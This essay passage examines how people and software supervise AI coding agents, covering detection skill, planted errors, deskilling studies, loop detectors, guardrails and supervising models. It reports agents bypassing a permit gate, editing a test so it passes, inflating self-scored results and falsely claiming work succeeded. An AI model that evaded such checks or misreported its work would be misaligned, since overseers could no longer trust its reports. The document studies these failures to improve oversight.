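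Researchers have recently applied this kind of analysis to a related skill, recognising AI-generated material. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a session that showed analysts 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones. The real images had flaws too, such as compression marks, so that analysts would learn that a flaw doesn't prove an image is fake. Because so few of the images were real, the training could have just taught analysts to answer "AI" more often, so the researchers calculated d′ and c from tests before and after training. They report that discrimination improved.

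The method of including flawed but genuine images would carry over well to training people to supervise agents. A course that shows only runs that went wrong will teach people that long runs and unexpected file changes are bad signs. Trainees also need to see long runs that were merely difficult and unexpected changes that the fix required.

Another way to rule out general suspicion is to make people choose between two items. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants had to decide which of two texts was written by an AI. People told after each answer whether they were right chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people without feedback. For this kind of test, d′ is √2 times z of the proportion correct, which gives about 0.55 with feedback and 0.19 without. Feedback therefore improved discrimination, though it was still low.

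Several people without feedback were consistently wrong. They had apparently settled on a misleading cue and kept using it because no one corrected them. No one in the feedback group showed this pattern. Experienced supervisors could hold similar mistaken beliefs about agents for years, such as that a detailed closing report means careful work.

Recognising AI text is a different task from finding an error in it, and none of these studies trained people on long agent sessions. For coding agents, the nearest evidence is the experiment with six Python functions, where programmers fixed more silent defects after seeing their earlier mistakes. Every participant saw their mistakes, so the improvement could also have come from practice or from suspecting that the task contained traps. A proper trial would give supervisors recorded sessions with known outcomes and train half of them using planted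 failures and feedback. Weeks later, it would test everyone on kinds of failure that the training had and hadn't covered.

### Judging before reading the agent's answer

In some exercises, people record their own view before they see the system's recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues call this pre-commitment. It should reduce anchoring, the tendency to agree with an answer because it came first.

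In the invoicing example, the developer could write down three expectations before reading the agent's report: the total should be 104.17, the test files should be unchanged, and any claim about the payment provider should have a source. Each takes a few seconds to check, and the agent's work fails all three. This is harder when the supervisor doesn't know the right answer, but they can usually still list what the agent has no reason to change.

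*EduPanel* (2026) offers some limited evidence on how people review an AI's output when they have a judgement of their own. Its system uses three AI agents to rate teaching videos. Experts who had their own ratings of the videos reviewed the system's ratings, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts agreed less with a planted error than with a correct rating 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They detected 29% of errors that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four.

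The experts seldom changed their ratings after seeing the system's. They revised 21% of the 312 ratings where the system was wrong, and 17% of those revisions (about 11) went in the wrong direction. But they also revised only 17% of the 960 ratings where the system was right. Committing to a view first may protect people from bad advice and also make them slower to take good advice. *EduPanel* can't show how large either effect is, because it had no comparison group that saw the system's ratings first.

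Mitchell and colleagues also suggest short questions at high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" At PocketOS, a useful answer would have been the assumption that the key could only manage web addresses. But the question would have had to appear before the agent used the key, and there was no approval step at that point.

### Learning a library with an AI assistant

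Supervisors can't check an agent with a skill they never learned. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI help gets in the way of learning a skill. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once, and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

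The assistant could produce complete solutions on request, but the group that had it finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthropic gives average quiz scores of 50% with the assistant and 67% without, a gap of 17 percentage points. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The difference is substantial (0.74 standard deviations, p = 0.01) and appeared at every level of coding experience.

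The largest gap was in the debugging questions, which ask people to find and explain errors in code. This comparison was exploratory, but debugging is the part of the quiz closest to supervising an agent. Shen and Tamkin's explanation is that people without the assistant ran into more errors and had to resolve them. In the spacecraft simulator, too, the people who encountered failures learned from them.

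How people used the assistant seems to have mattered as well:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then delegated | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it repeatedly debug or verify their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
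| Had it write code, then asked how the code worked | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

People who asked only about concepts did about as well as those without AI. The lowest scorers sent the assistant many queries but relied on it to solve their problems, so activity was again a poor sign of understanding. These groups are very small, and people chose their own approach. Someone who already understands programming well may both ask better questions and score higher, so the table doesn't prove that asking differently would have raised anyone's score.

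In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke raises several objections to the trial. He points out that half of the AI group spent most of their time retyping the assistant's code by hand. Without those participants, AI users were 25% faster, so the trial is poor evidence that AI saves no time. The assistant was also GPT-4o, an old model even at the time. It ran in a chat window and could not edit files or run commands as an agent does.

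Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task they delegate, but argues that they may complete more tasks. If programmers learn 75% as much from each task, they have to complete a third more tasks to learn the same amount overall. The time saved in this trial was far too small for that. A modern agent could save enough time, but a programmer who delegates twenty tasks may learn a little about many parts of a system and still be unable to debug any of them.

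Shen and Tamkin suspect that agents would harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because users no longer have to think about how to phrase each question, but their trial didn't test this. They also gave the quiz right after the task, so the results can't show whether the gap would last for months or whether programmers would catch up when they next used the library.

Other studies with weaker designs suggest something similar. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) had people solve logic puzzles alone, then with AI help available on request, then alone again. People used the help more when it was cheaper, and those who asked for it did worse once it was gone. This may be because people who were already struggling were more likely to ask.

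*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Practice patterns that suggest AI use were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had qualified for elite contests. One interpretation is that people must perform without AI to qualify, which selects for those who use AI to support their practice rather than to avoid practising.

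*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that AI has not been shown to erode learning on a large scale. Controlled studies repeatedly find that AI help improves the immediate result and leaves later unaided ability unchanged or lower, depending on how people interact with the AI. But these studies are small, and the usage records that cover millions of people don't measure what anyone has learned.

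### Endoscopists with and without AI

Shen and Tamkin studied a skill that people had not yet learned. Most of the direct evidence on losing a skill already learned comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel through a camera. Some doctors use software that marks suspicious areas on the screen. If the software misses a growth, the doctor has to spot it unaided, which is close to the skill a supervisor needs.

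The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). They compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The 19 endoscopists were all experienced. The share of procedures in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

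Doctors and patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, and the patients or the season may have differed. Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill, so a change in habit is a plausible explanation. A doctor used to waiting for a marker on the screen may search less actively when the markers are off.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 supports that interpretation. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before they had the software, while they had it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted the procedures in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

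| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last, so they had not lost skill or clearly gained any. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures during the second period, while the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss may therefore disappear once people work unaided again.

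The Norwegian result is somewhat reassuring about experienced doctors. Their odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% interval of 0.76 to 1.12. That interval excludes a fall as steep as the Polish study's central estimate of 0.69, but not a smaller one. The two studies also measured different outcomes, and small adenomas count in only one of them.

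The results for the less experienced doctors are harder to interpret. Their three phases took about two years, and they would have been improving over that time anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

An office that uses agents every day resembles the Polish setting more than the Norwegian one. Its supervisors don't have a period of working without the agents. If unaided skill recovers only after people stop relying on AI, theirs would have no chance to recover.

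### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues make the broadest claim of this kind, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's argument to agents and add a feedback loop. People who delegate more get less practice at looking for evidence and reasoning through problems, so they become worse at both and approve more of what the agent proposes. If developers treat those approvals as a sign of good work and train on them, later agents will become better at producing plans that are easy to approve, such as confident summaries that people can skim. Supervisors will then have even less reason to think.

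Each step is plausible, but the studies of programmers and endoscopists address only the first, and none of them followed people who supervise agents. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility and give no data on whether it occurs.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan is unfolding. That is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it isn't evidence that adaptation fails. The warned students in Berlin caught up after a single missed alarm, which shows that people can adjust quickly when failures are visible.

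They also propose a long list of remedies, and the evidence behind them varies:

| Remedy | What it involves | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | The employer inserts known errors and sees whether the supervisor catches them | The Berlin experiments found better checking, mostly for the kind of failure people had met |
| Pre-commitment | The supervisor records a judgement before seeing the agent's | Plausible from research on anchoring; *EduPanel* suggests that people keep their own ratings even when the AI is right |
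| Unaided practice | The supervisor regularly does the underlying work without AI | Indirect, from the programming trial and the Norwegian endoscopists |
| Breaks and rotation | People change tasks before their attention declines | Indirect, from research on long watches |
| Tracking of reviews | Software flags reviewers whose checks get shorter while approvals stay constant | Shorter checks could also mean growing skill |

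Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may start working to score well on the measure. They also cite early evidence that users tend to dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

Planted errors have the strongest support, and they also make bad work less rare. Suppose the supervisor with a d′ of 1.90 wants to make as few mistakes as possible. If eight runs in a thousand are bad, the best threshold misses about 94% of them, because a lower threshold would add more false alarms than correct ones. If the employer adds 50 planted failures, 58 of 1,050 runs are bad, and the best threshold misses about 71%. The supervisor then catches two of the eight real failures on average instead of fewer than one, but also raises about seven false alarms.

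All of that gain comes from a lower threshold, since d′ stays the same. The gain is still useful if missing a failure is much worse than raising a false alarm. Feedback on the planted errors might also raise d′, but only if those errors resemble real ones, and the person planting them can include only failures they have thought of. Employers also need a reliable way to remove planted errors that nobody catches.

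Planting errors is a slow way to measure a supervisor's skill. A supervisor who catches six of ten planted errors could have a true hit rate from about 26% to 88%. Narrowing that range to roughly 50% to 70% takes about a hundred planted errors, and the employer would still have to count false alarms.

It can be hard to get people to practice without AI. In an early pilot before Shen and Tamkin's main trial, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter instructions. The researchers had to change recruitment platforms and use screen recordings to get a group that complied. An employer who sets aside an afternoon a week for work without AI may find that employees still use it for much of that work.

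### What Article 14 asks of overseers

European law already relies on people being able to learn and keep this skill. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, so that people can oversee them effectively. According to a summary by Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard, override or reverse that output, and intervene while the system is running.

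These duties cover most of what a supervisor of agents does, but an ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside the high-risk category. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for systems such as hiring tools and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Organisations therefore need to confirm which date now applies to their system.

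Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether a person can realistically do it at each decision. Alertness to automation bias is the clearest example, because warnings often failed to produce it in the Berlin experiments. A company that can show only that its overseers received a warning has little evidence that they would notice an error. It would have much better evidence if it planted errors and recorded how many the overseers caught and how often they raised false alarms.

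## Can software do the noticing?

Software already monitors agents for some off-track behaviour. The simplest tools count repeated steps. The most elaborate are supervising models, which are AI models that monitor another agent's work and can raise an alarm or intervene. An employer can test these tools with planted errors, just as it can test a person, and their performance doesn't decline after half an hour of monitoring. How much of the noticing they can take over depends on the cue, and circling is the easiest to detect automatically.

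### Counting repeats

A loop detector needs only a few lines of code. After each step, the scaffold stores the action and its result, and it raises an alarm if the same pair occurs k times within the last W steps. Here is the rule with k = 3 and W = 6, applied to a ten-step version of the invoicing example:

| Step | Action | Result | Count in the last six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the rounding code | File contents | 1 |
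| 2 | Round only the final total | Saved | 1 |
| 3 | Run the invoice test | Total is 104.16 | 1 |
| 4 | Use a different rounding function | Saved | 1 |
| 5 | Run the invoice test | Total is 104.16 | 2 |
| 6 | Move the arithmetic into a helper function | Saved | 1 |
| 7 | Run the invoice test | Total is 104.16 | 3 (alarm) |
| 8 | Open the currency settings | File contents | 1 |
| 9 | Keep more decimal places | Saved | 1 |
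| 10 | Run the invoice test | Total is 104.16 | 3 (alarm) |

The alarm goes off at the third failed attempt, whereas the original agent made nine. A detector that counts only unbroken streaks would have missed the loop, because every edit in the invoicing example would reset the count. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a detector of this kind, which sends the agent a reminder after five identical calls in a row and ends the run after eight identical failures.

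*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a detector with a window of 20 calls that catches stuck loops within three repetitions. It compares actions but not results, so it could also fire when an agent reruns the same tests after each successful fix. Comparing results as well would prevent that false alarm, but the detector would still fire if an agent started a deployment, checked its status once a minute, and got "in progress" three times, even though the agent was right to wait.

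The rule also misses loops in which the agent varies its actions but makes no progress. The agent might run the invoice test, then the full test suite, then a short script that prints the total. All three show 104.16, but no pair of action and result occurs twice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a second alarm that goes off when the agent's state hasn't changed in k steps. For the invoicing agent, "state" would have to mean the failing total, because the files change with every attempt.

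A language model can also judge whether differently worded steps amount to the same thing. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a guard in which a small model compares an agent's answers once the agent has submitted three or more without doing other work in between. If the answers mean the same thing, the run ends. Short answers are easy to compare, but it is much harder to tell whether three different edits rest on the same wrong diagnosis, which a human supervisor would otherwise have to judge.

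Even a genuine repeat doesn't prove that a run is failing. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counted a run as looping if the agent repeated a call and got the same result even once. Across six models, 59.5% of looping runs failed, compared with 33.4% of the rest. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the figures were 85% and 68%. If that model looped in about 57% of these runs, as it did on the main test tasks, an alarm at the first repeat would flag about 63% of its failing runs and 39% of its successful ones, a d′ of only about 0.6. Requiring more repeats (a higher k) should reduce false alarms, but it also delays the alarm.

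Once the detector fires, the scaffold can prompt the agent to stop repeating itself. In *RADAgent* (2026), a system for processing DNA sequencing data, an automatic nudge ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases. But ending a loop may not get the task done. Chen and colleagues tried blocking duplicate calls and returning the earlier result instead. Qwen3-8B still proposed a call it had already made in about 70% of tasks, and its success rate stayed at 25%.

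Training the model against its own loops cut the share of looping runs from 57.3% to 6.1%, but the success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. At points where the untrained model had looped, the trained model was much more likely to declare the task finished (24% against 4%). Most runs still failed, but far fewer contained the repetition that might have alerted a supervisor. The success rate of two larger models rose by about seven percentage points, so the training can also help an agent recover.

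### Rules the agent can't skip

Software can check whether an agent followed an explicit instruction if the evidence is in files or commands. In the invoicing case, a program could compare the changed files with a list of protected ones and reject the edit to the test. This check would catch every such edit without anyone watching, as long as the agent couldn't bypass it.

Christopher Meiklejohn, who is building a social app for live music mostly with a coding agent, found that this condition fails easily. *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a gate that required every proposed change to include a permit file stating the change's scope and pointing to evidence that it worked. Agents skipped, broke or bypassed the permit nine times. An early version of the check ran on a developer's computer only if someone had installed it, and the agents had no reason to install it.

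Once the gate worked as designed, an agent filed correct paperwork for a change that left every page blank. The tests missed the failure because they checked the page while it was loading, and it crashed afterwards. Putting the repair through the gate would have taken about ten minutes during a live show, so Meiklejohn bypassed it and restored an earlier version directly through the hosting provider.

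Meiklejohn (2026) reviewed the project in May in *Babysitting the Agent*. The project had gained 52 more guardrails in the previous two weeks, each in response to a specific incident. One blocked uploads unless the tests had run since the latest change, because the agent had cited an old test run from another line of work. Another blocked edits to work that had already been merged. A third rejected colours written directly into the code, which broke the app's dark mode. Each guardrail stopped the failure it was written for, but the agent then failed in some other way.

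Automatic checks can also let an agent correct itself before a person has to notice a problem. In Böckeler's *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), one rule prevents the code that fetches outside data from using the layer above it. The agent broke rules of this kind a handful of times, read the error messages and fixed the code. Böckeler also let it suppress certain warnings or slightly raise a limit when it judged that a rule didn't fit. Those exceptions were a good place to start her review because they showed where the agent had departed from her standards.

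Her structural rules can check only what is visible in imports, file names and folders. An instruction such as "change as little as possible" is harder to check automatically. In the session logs, one agent built a full migration procedure for a single database column. A limit on changed lines might have stopped it, but would also block legitimate large changes.

### Comparing the report with the log

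To check for confident improvisation, software can split an agent's report into separate claims and look for a logged event that supports each one. The invoicing agent's report would come out like this:

| Claim | Evidence in the log | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All tests pass | A passing run after the last edit | Supported, but the agent had changed the test |
| The payment provider cuts off fractions of a cent | No search and no document opened | Unsupported |
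| The program now follows the provider's rule | No source for the rule | Unsupported |

An ordinary program can check the first claim, but checking the other two requires a language model to match sentences with events. Although a claim whose source is missing may still be true, the supervisor knows to look it up.

The evidence is also weaker if the agent produces it. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which agents inflated their results when they could score their own work, for example by testing on a favourable part of the data. Those researchers had a separate agent score the work on held-back data, and another agent compare each claimed gain with the record.

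A report can match the log and still be wrong about the product. When Meiklejohn's agent redesigned the app's festival pages, the log showed 543 passing tests and no failures. On the live site, the main banner was a solid black rectangle and the cards didn't respond to clicks. Böckeler found a similar gap in a test suite her agent wrote. The tests ran every statement in one file but passed even after 13 deliberate changes to that file's code.

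Meiklejohn also kept a database of the agent's notable failures. In 11 of the 22 incidents from the first week and 16 of the 34 from the second, the agent had wrongly claimed that something worked. The share stayed at about half while the number of guardrails grew. These are one developer's records of problems that somebody noticed, and they don't show how many failures the guardrails prevented.

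### Replaying a run with one different action

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether a supervising model can prevent damage as well as raise an alarm. The agents do back-office work for a simulated online shop, such as paying compensation for late deliveries and handling product recalls. A program compares the final records with the correct ones, so nobody has to judge the result. The simulation can also return to the exact state before any step.

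When a supervising model replaces one of the agent's actions, the simulation carries out the new action and the same agent continues alone, five times over. As a control, the simulation goes back to the same point, repeats the agent's original action, and again lets it continue five times. If s continuations succeed with the new action and b with the original one, the damage prevented, in percentage points, is

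100 × (s − b) / 5.

Without the control, the supervising model would get credit whenever the agent recovered by luck. In one failed run, the only fault was a missing or incomplete email to a customer. Several models proposed a better email and scored +80, because all five continuations then succeeded, compared with one of five in the control. Another model changed a refund amount instead and scored −60, because none of its continuations succeeded, compared with three of five in its control.

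The live test used 87 runs, of which 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success. Before every irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervising model saw the run so far and could let the action proceed or replace it. A run had 17 of these checkpoints on average. The model was not told how the run would end. It could intervene only once per run, and doing so deducted five points. The net score is the average damage prevented per run, minus those deductions.

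| Supervising model | Net score | Damage prevented in failing runs | Failing runs with an intervention | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +29.1 | +45.5 | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +27.5 | +43.5 | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +21.7 | +35.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +19.7 | +32.9 | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +18.1 | +30.6 | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 |

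The difference between the top two could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a small model that anyone can download, so this kind of supervision may not require the largest models.

All five models intervened in nearly every failing run, but even the best raised the success rate by less than half. The models seem much better at noticing than at correcting. Gemini had 59 hits out of 62 failing runs and 2 false alarms out of 25 other runs, which gives a d′ of about 3.1, well above the 1.90 of the human supervisor in the earlier examples. But a model that intervened in a failing run may have acted on a vague suspicion without finding the actual mistake.

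The good and bad runs also came mostly from different agents. Qwen 3.8 Flash, the strongest agent, produced 18 of the 25 successful runs and none of the failing ones, so a supervising model could have scored well just by distrusting the weaker agents. Canale and Soulis checked this with six more successful runs by weaker agents. False alarms were less common on the weaker agents' successful runs (8%) than on Qwen's (18%), whereas such distrust would have made them more common.

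In this test, 71% of runs were bad. If only 0.8% were, the rate for the model that cheats least in Gray Swan's benchmark, about 9% of Gemini's interventions would be in bad runs, assuming the same hit and false-alarm rates. If false alarms do no harm beyond their five-point penalty, interventions would lose more points than they gain once fewer than about 1% of runs are bad. That threshold is very rough, because two false alarms in 25 runs are compatible with an actual false-alarm rate anywhere from 1% to 26%.

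The failures were also unusually stable, because Canale and Soulis kept only those that an agent repeated in at least two of three fresh attempts and rarely escaped when restarted. The agents were small models, and the study included no human supervisors for comparison.

### Explaining a failure and catching it live

In another part of the study, 13 models diagnosed the 62 failed runs afterwards. Each model saw the whole run, knew it had failed, and could replace one action at any step. Grok 4.7 scored highest at +51.3, but no difference between any two models was statistically reliable. There were five failures that no model repaired, probably because some runs contain several independent mistakes and replacing one action can't fix them all.

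Four models did both tasks, and only GPT-6.1 Sol showed a clear difference between reviewing runs afterwards and supervising them live. On the same 62 runs, it scored +45.2 afterwards and +30.6 live, a drop of 14.5 points with a 95% interval of 5 to 23. Someone who investigates a failure afterwards knows there is a mistake to find, and later steps often reveal it. A live supervisor has to decide before the consequences appear. In this test, the supervisor could intervene only once, so intervening too early made it impossible to intervene on a later mistake.

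GPT-6.1 Sol often seems to have intervened too early. In 40% of the runs, it intervened before the step it later identified as decisive. In 81% of its interventions in failing runs, it made the agent read a document or record, compared with 41% to 48% for the other models. The agent then had to draw the right conclusion itself and could repeat its mistake. An employer who picks a supervising model for its convincing incident reports may therefore not get the one that prevents the most incidents. The same may be true of human supervisors, but this study didn't test them.

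### What a scientist saw in the plots

Luthra and colleagues had a person and several agents check the same work. In three sessions at an X-ray facility in New York State, one scientist directed a lead agent and four specialist agents. The specialists ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose the next measurement and drew live plots. AI models later searched the complete message logs for corrected errors and traced who had introduced and caught each one. The table combines the errors from all three sessions, leaving out 36 with no identifiable origin.

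| Who made the error | Errors | Caught by the same participant | Caught by the scientist | Caught by another agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 21 | 2 | – | 19 |
| Lead agent | 190 | 88 | 27 | 75 |
| Specialist agents | 145 | 39 | 26 | 80 |

The scientist caught only 53 of the agents' 335 errors (16%), but catching these often required scientific judgement or looking at the plots. For example, the scientist noticed that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong crystal structure, and that the analysis had assigned orientations where the data had no valid peak.

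In another case, the instrument was supposed to move in steps as small as 0.01 mm. The lead agent had confirmed the setting, but the scientist saw on a plot that the measured points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. A specialist agent then found and corrected the fault in the code. Similarly, Meiklejohn's festival pages passed their tests, but a person who opened the site saw at once that something was wrong.

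The agents were better placed to find errors that showed up in files and calculations. They caught a wrong data folder, a value off by a factor of ten, and the scientist's mistaken belief that no data had arrived yet. They also corrected each other. In the second session, the lead agent had a smaller context window, and the scaffold compressed its history 21 times. The specialists caught 43 of its 73 errors in that session, many of them false statements about the specialists' own programs.

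These are shares of the errors that somebody caught, so they don't show what fraction of all errors anyone caught. The data also come from only one scientist and one set of agents. Two other models rechecked the 392 corrections and fully confirmed only 79% and 84% of them.

### More agents and the same blind spots

A second checker helps most when it misses different errors from the first. Suppose a person and a supervising model each miss 40% of bad runs. If their misses are unrelated, 16% of bad runs get past both, but if they miss the same runs, 40% still get through and the second check adds only false alarms. Copies of one model are especially likely to miss the same runs.

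Agents in a team may also check less because no single agent is responsible for checking. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had agents build a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below $1,000 per patient, but meeting both targets was impossible with their data. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager divided it among eight coders based on the same model.

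With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent Claude models and small for two more. Teams were less likely than the single agent to run the finished program on real data, to see that it missed patients, and to fix the problem when they did see it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap. They explained much less in a second task, recommending news articles, and the researchers didn't vary them experimentally, so the behaviours may not be the whole cause.

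Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change any file. This suggests that a supervising model needs to be responsible for the finished result, since eight agents that each check their own part may leave the whole unchecked. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models.

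*ReplayRCA* suggests that a supervising model can overcome blind spots it shares with the agent. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the agent in 41 of the 62 failing runs, yet it was also one of the two best supervising models. It supervised at its highest reasoning setting, with clear instructions to look for mistakes, but worked as an agent with reasoning turned off. Some of its errors therefore probably came from working without reasoning, and the same model could catch them on a slower second look. That wouldn't help with a false belief that the model holds however long it reasons.

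People can share an agent's blind spots too. Meiklejohn approved a series of repairs to the permit gate that only added sentences to an instruction file, and later admitted to assuming, as the agents had, that a written rule would work as a constraint.

### Another machine to trust

A supervisor who reads only the runs that an alarm flags has far less to read and a much better chance of finding a problem, even if most of the alarms are false. But the alarm is also an automated system, and people become complacent about alarms that usually work.

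None of these studies measured whether people notice more with a loop detector or supervising model than without one. Böckeler's checks improved her experience of reviewing, but she worried that they could create "a false sense of security". Meiklejohn describes this happening with the permit gate, where concentrating on whether agents had filed their permits meant forgetting to ask whether the permits proved anything.

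If a detector raises no alarm, that is evidence only about the failures it can detect. A loop detector can't detect an invented payment rule, and a list of protected files can't detect a black banner. An alarm panel could make this clearer by listing what it checked and what it didn't. A single green tick doesn't show what went unchecked, and in the third Magentic-UI study, a display with green ticks left people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

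A supervisor can also check for failures the software missed by reading a random sample of unflagged runs. If the reader would recognise every failure and finds none in 100 such runs, the failure rate among unflagged runs is probably below 3%. If the reader catches only 39% of failures, the rate at which programmers fixed silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*, finding none is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 8%.
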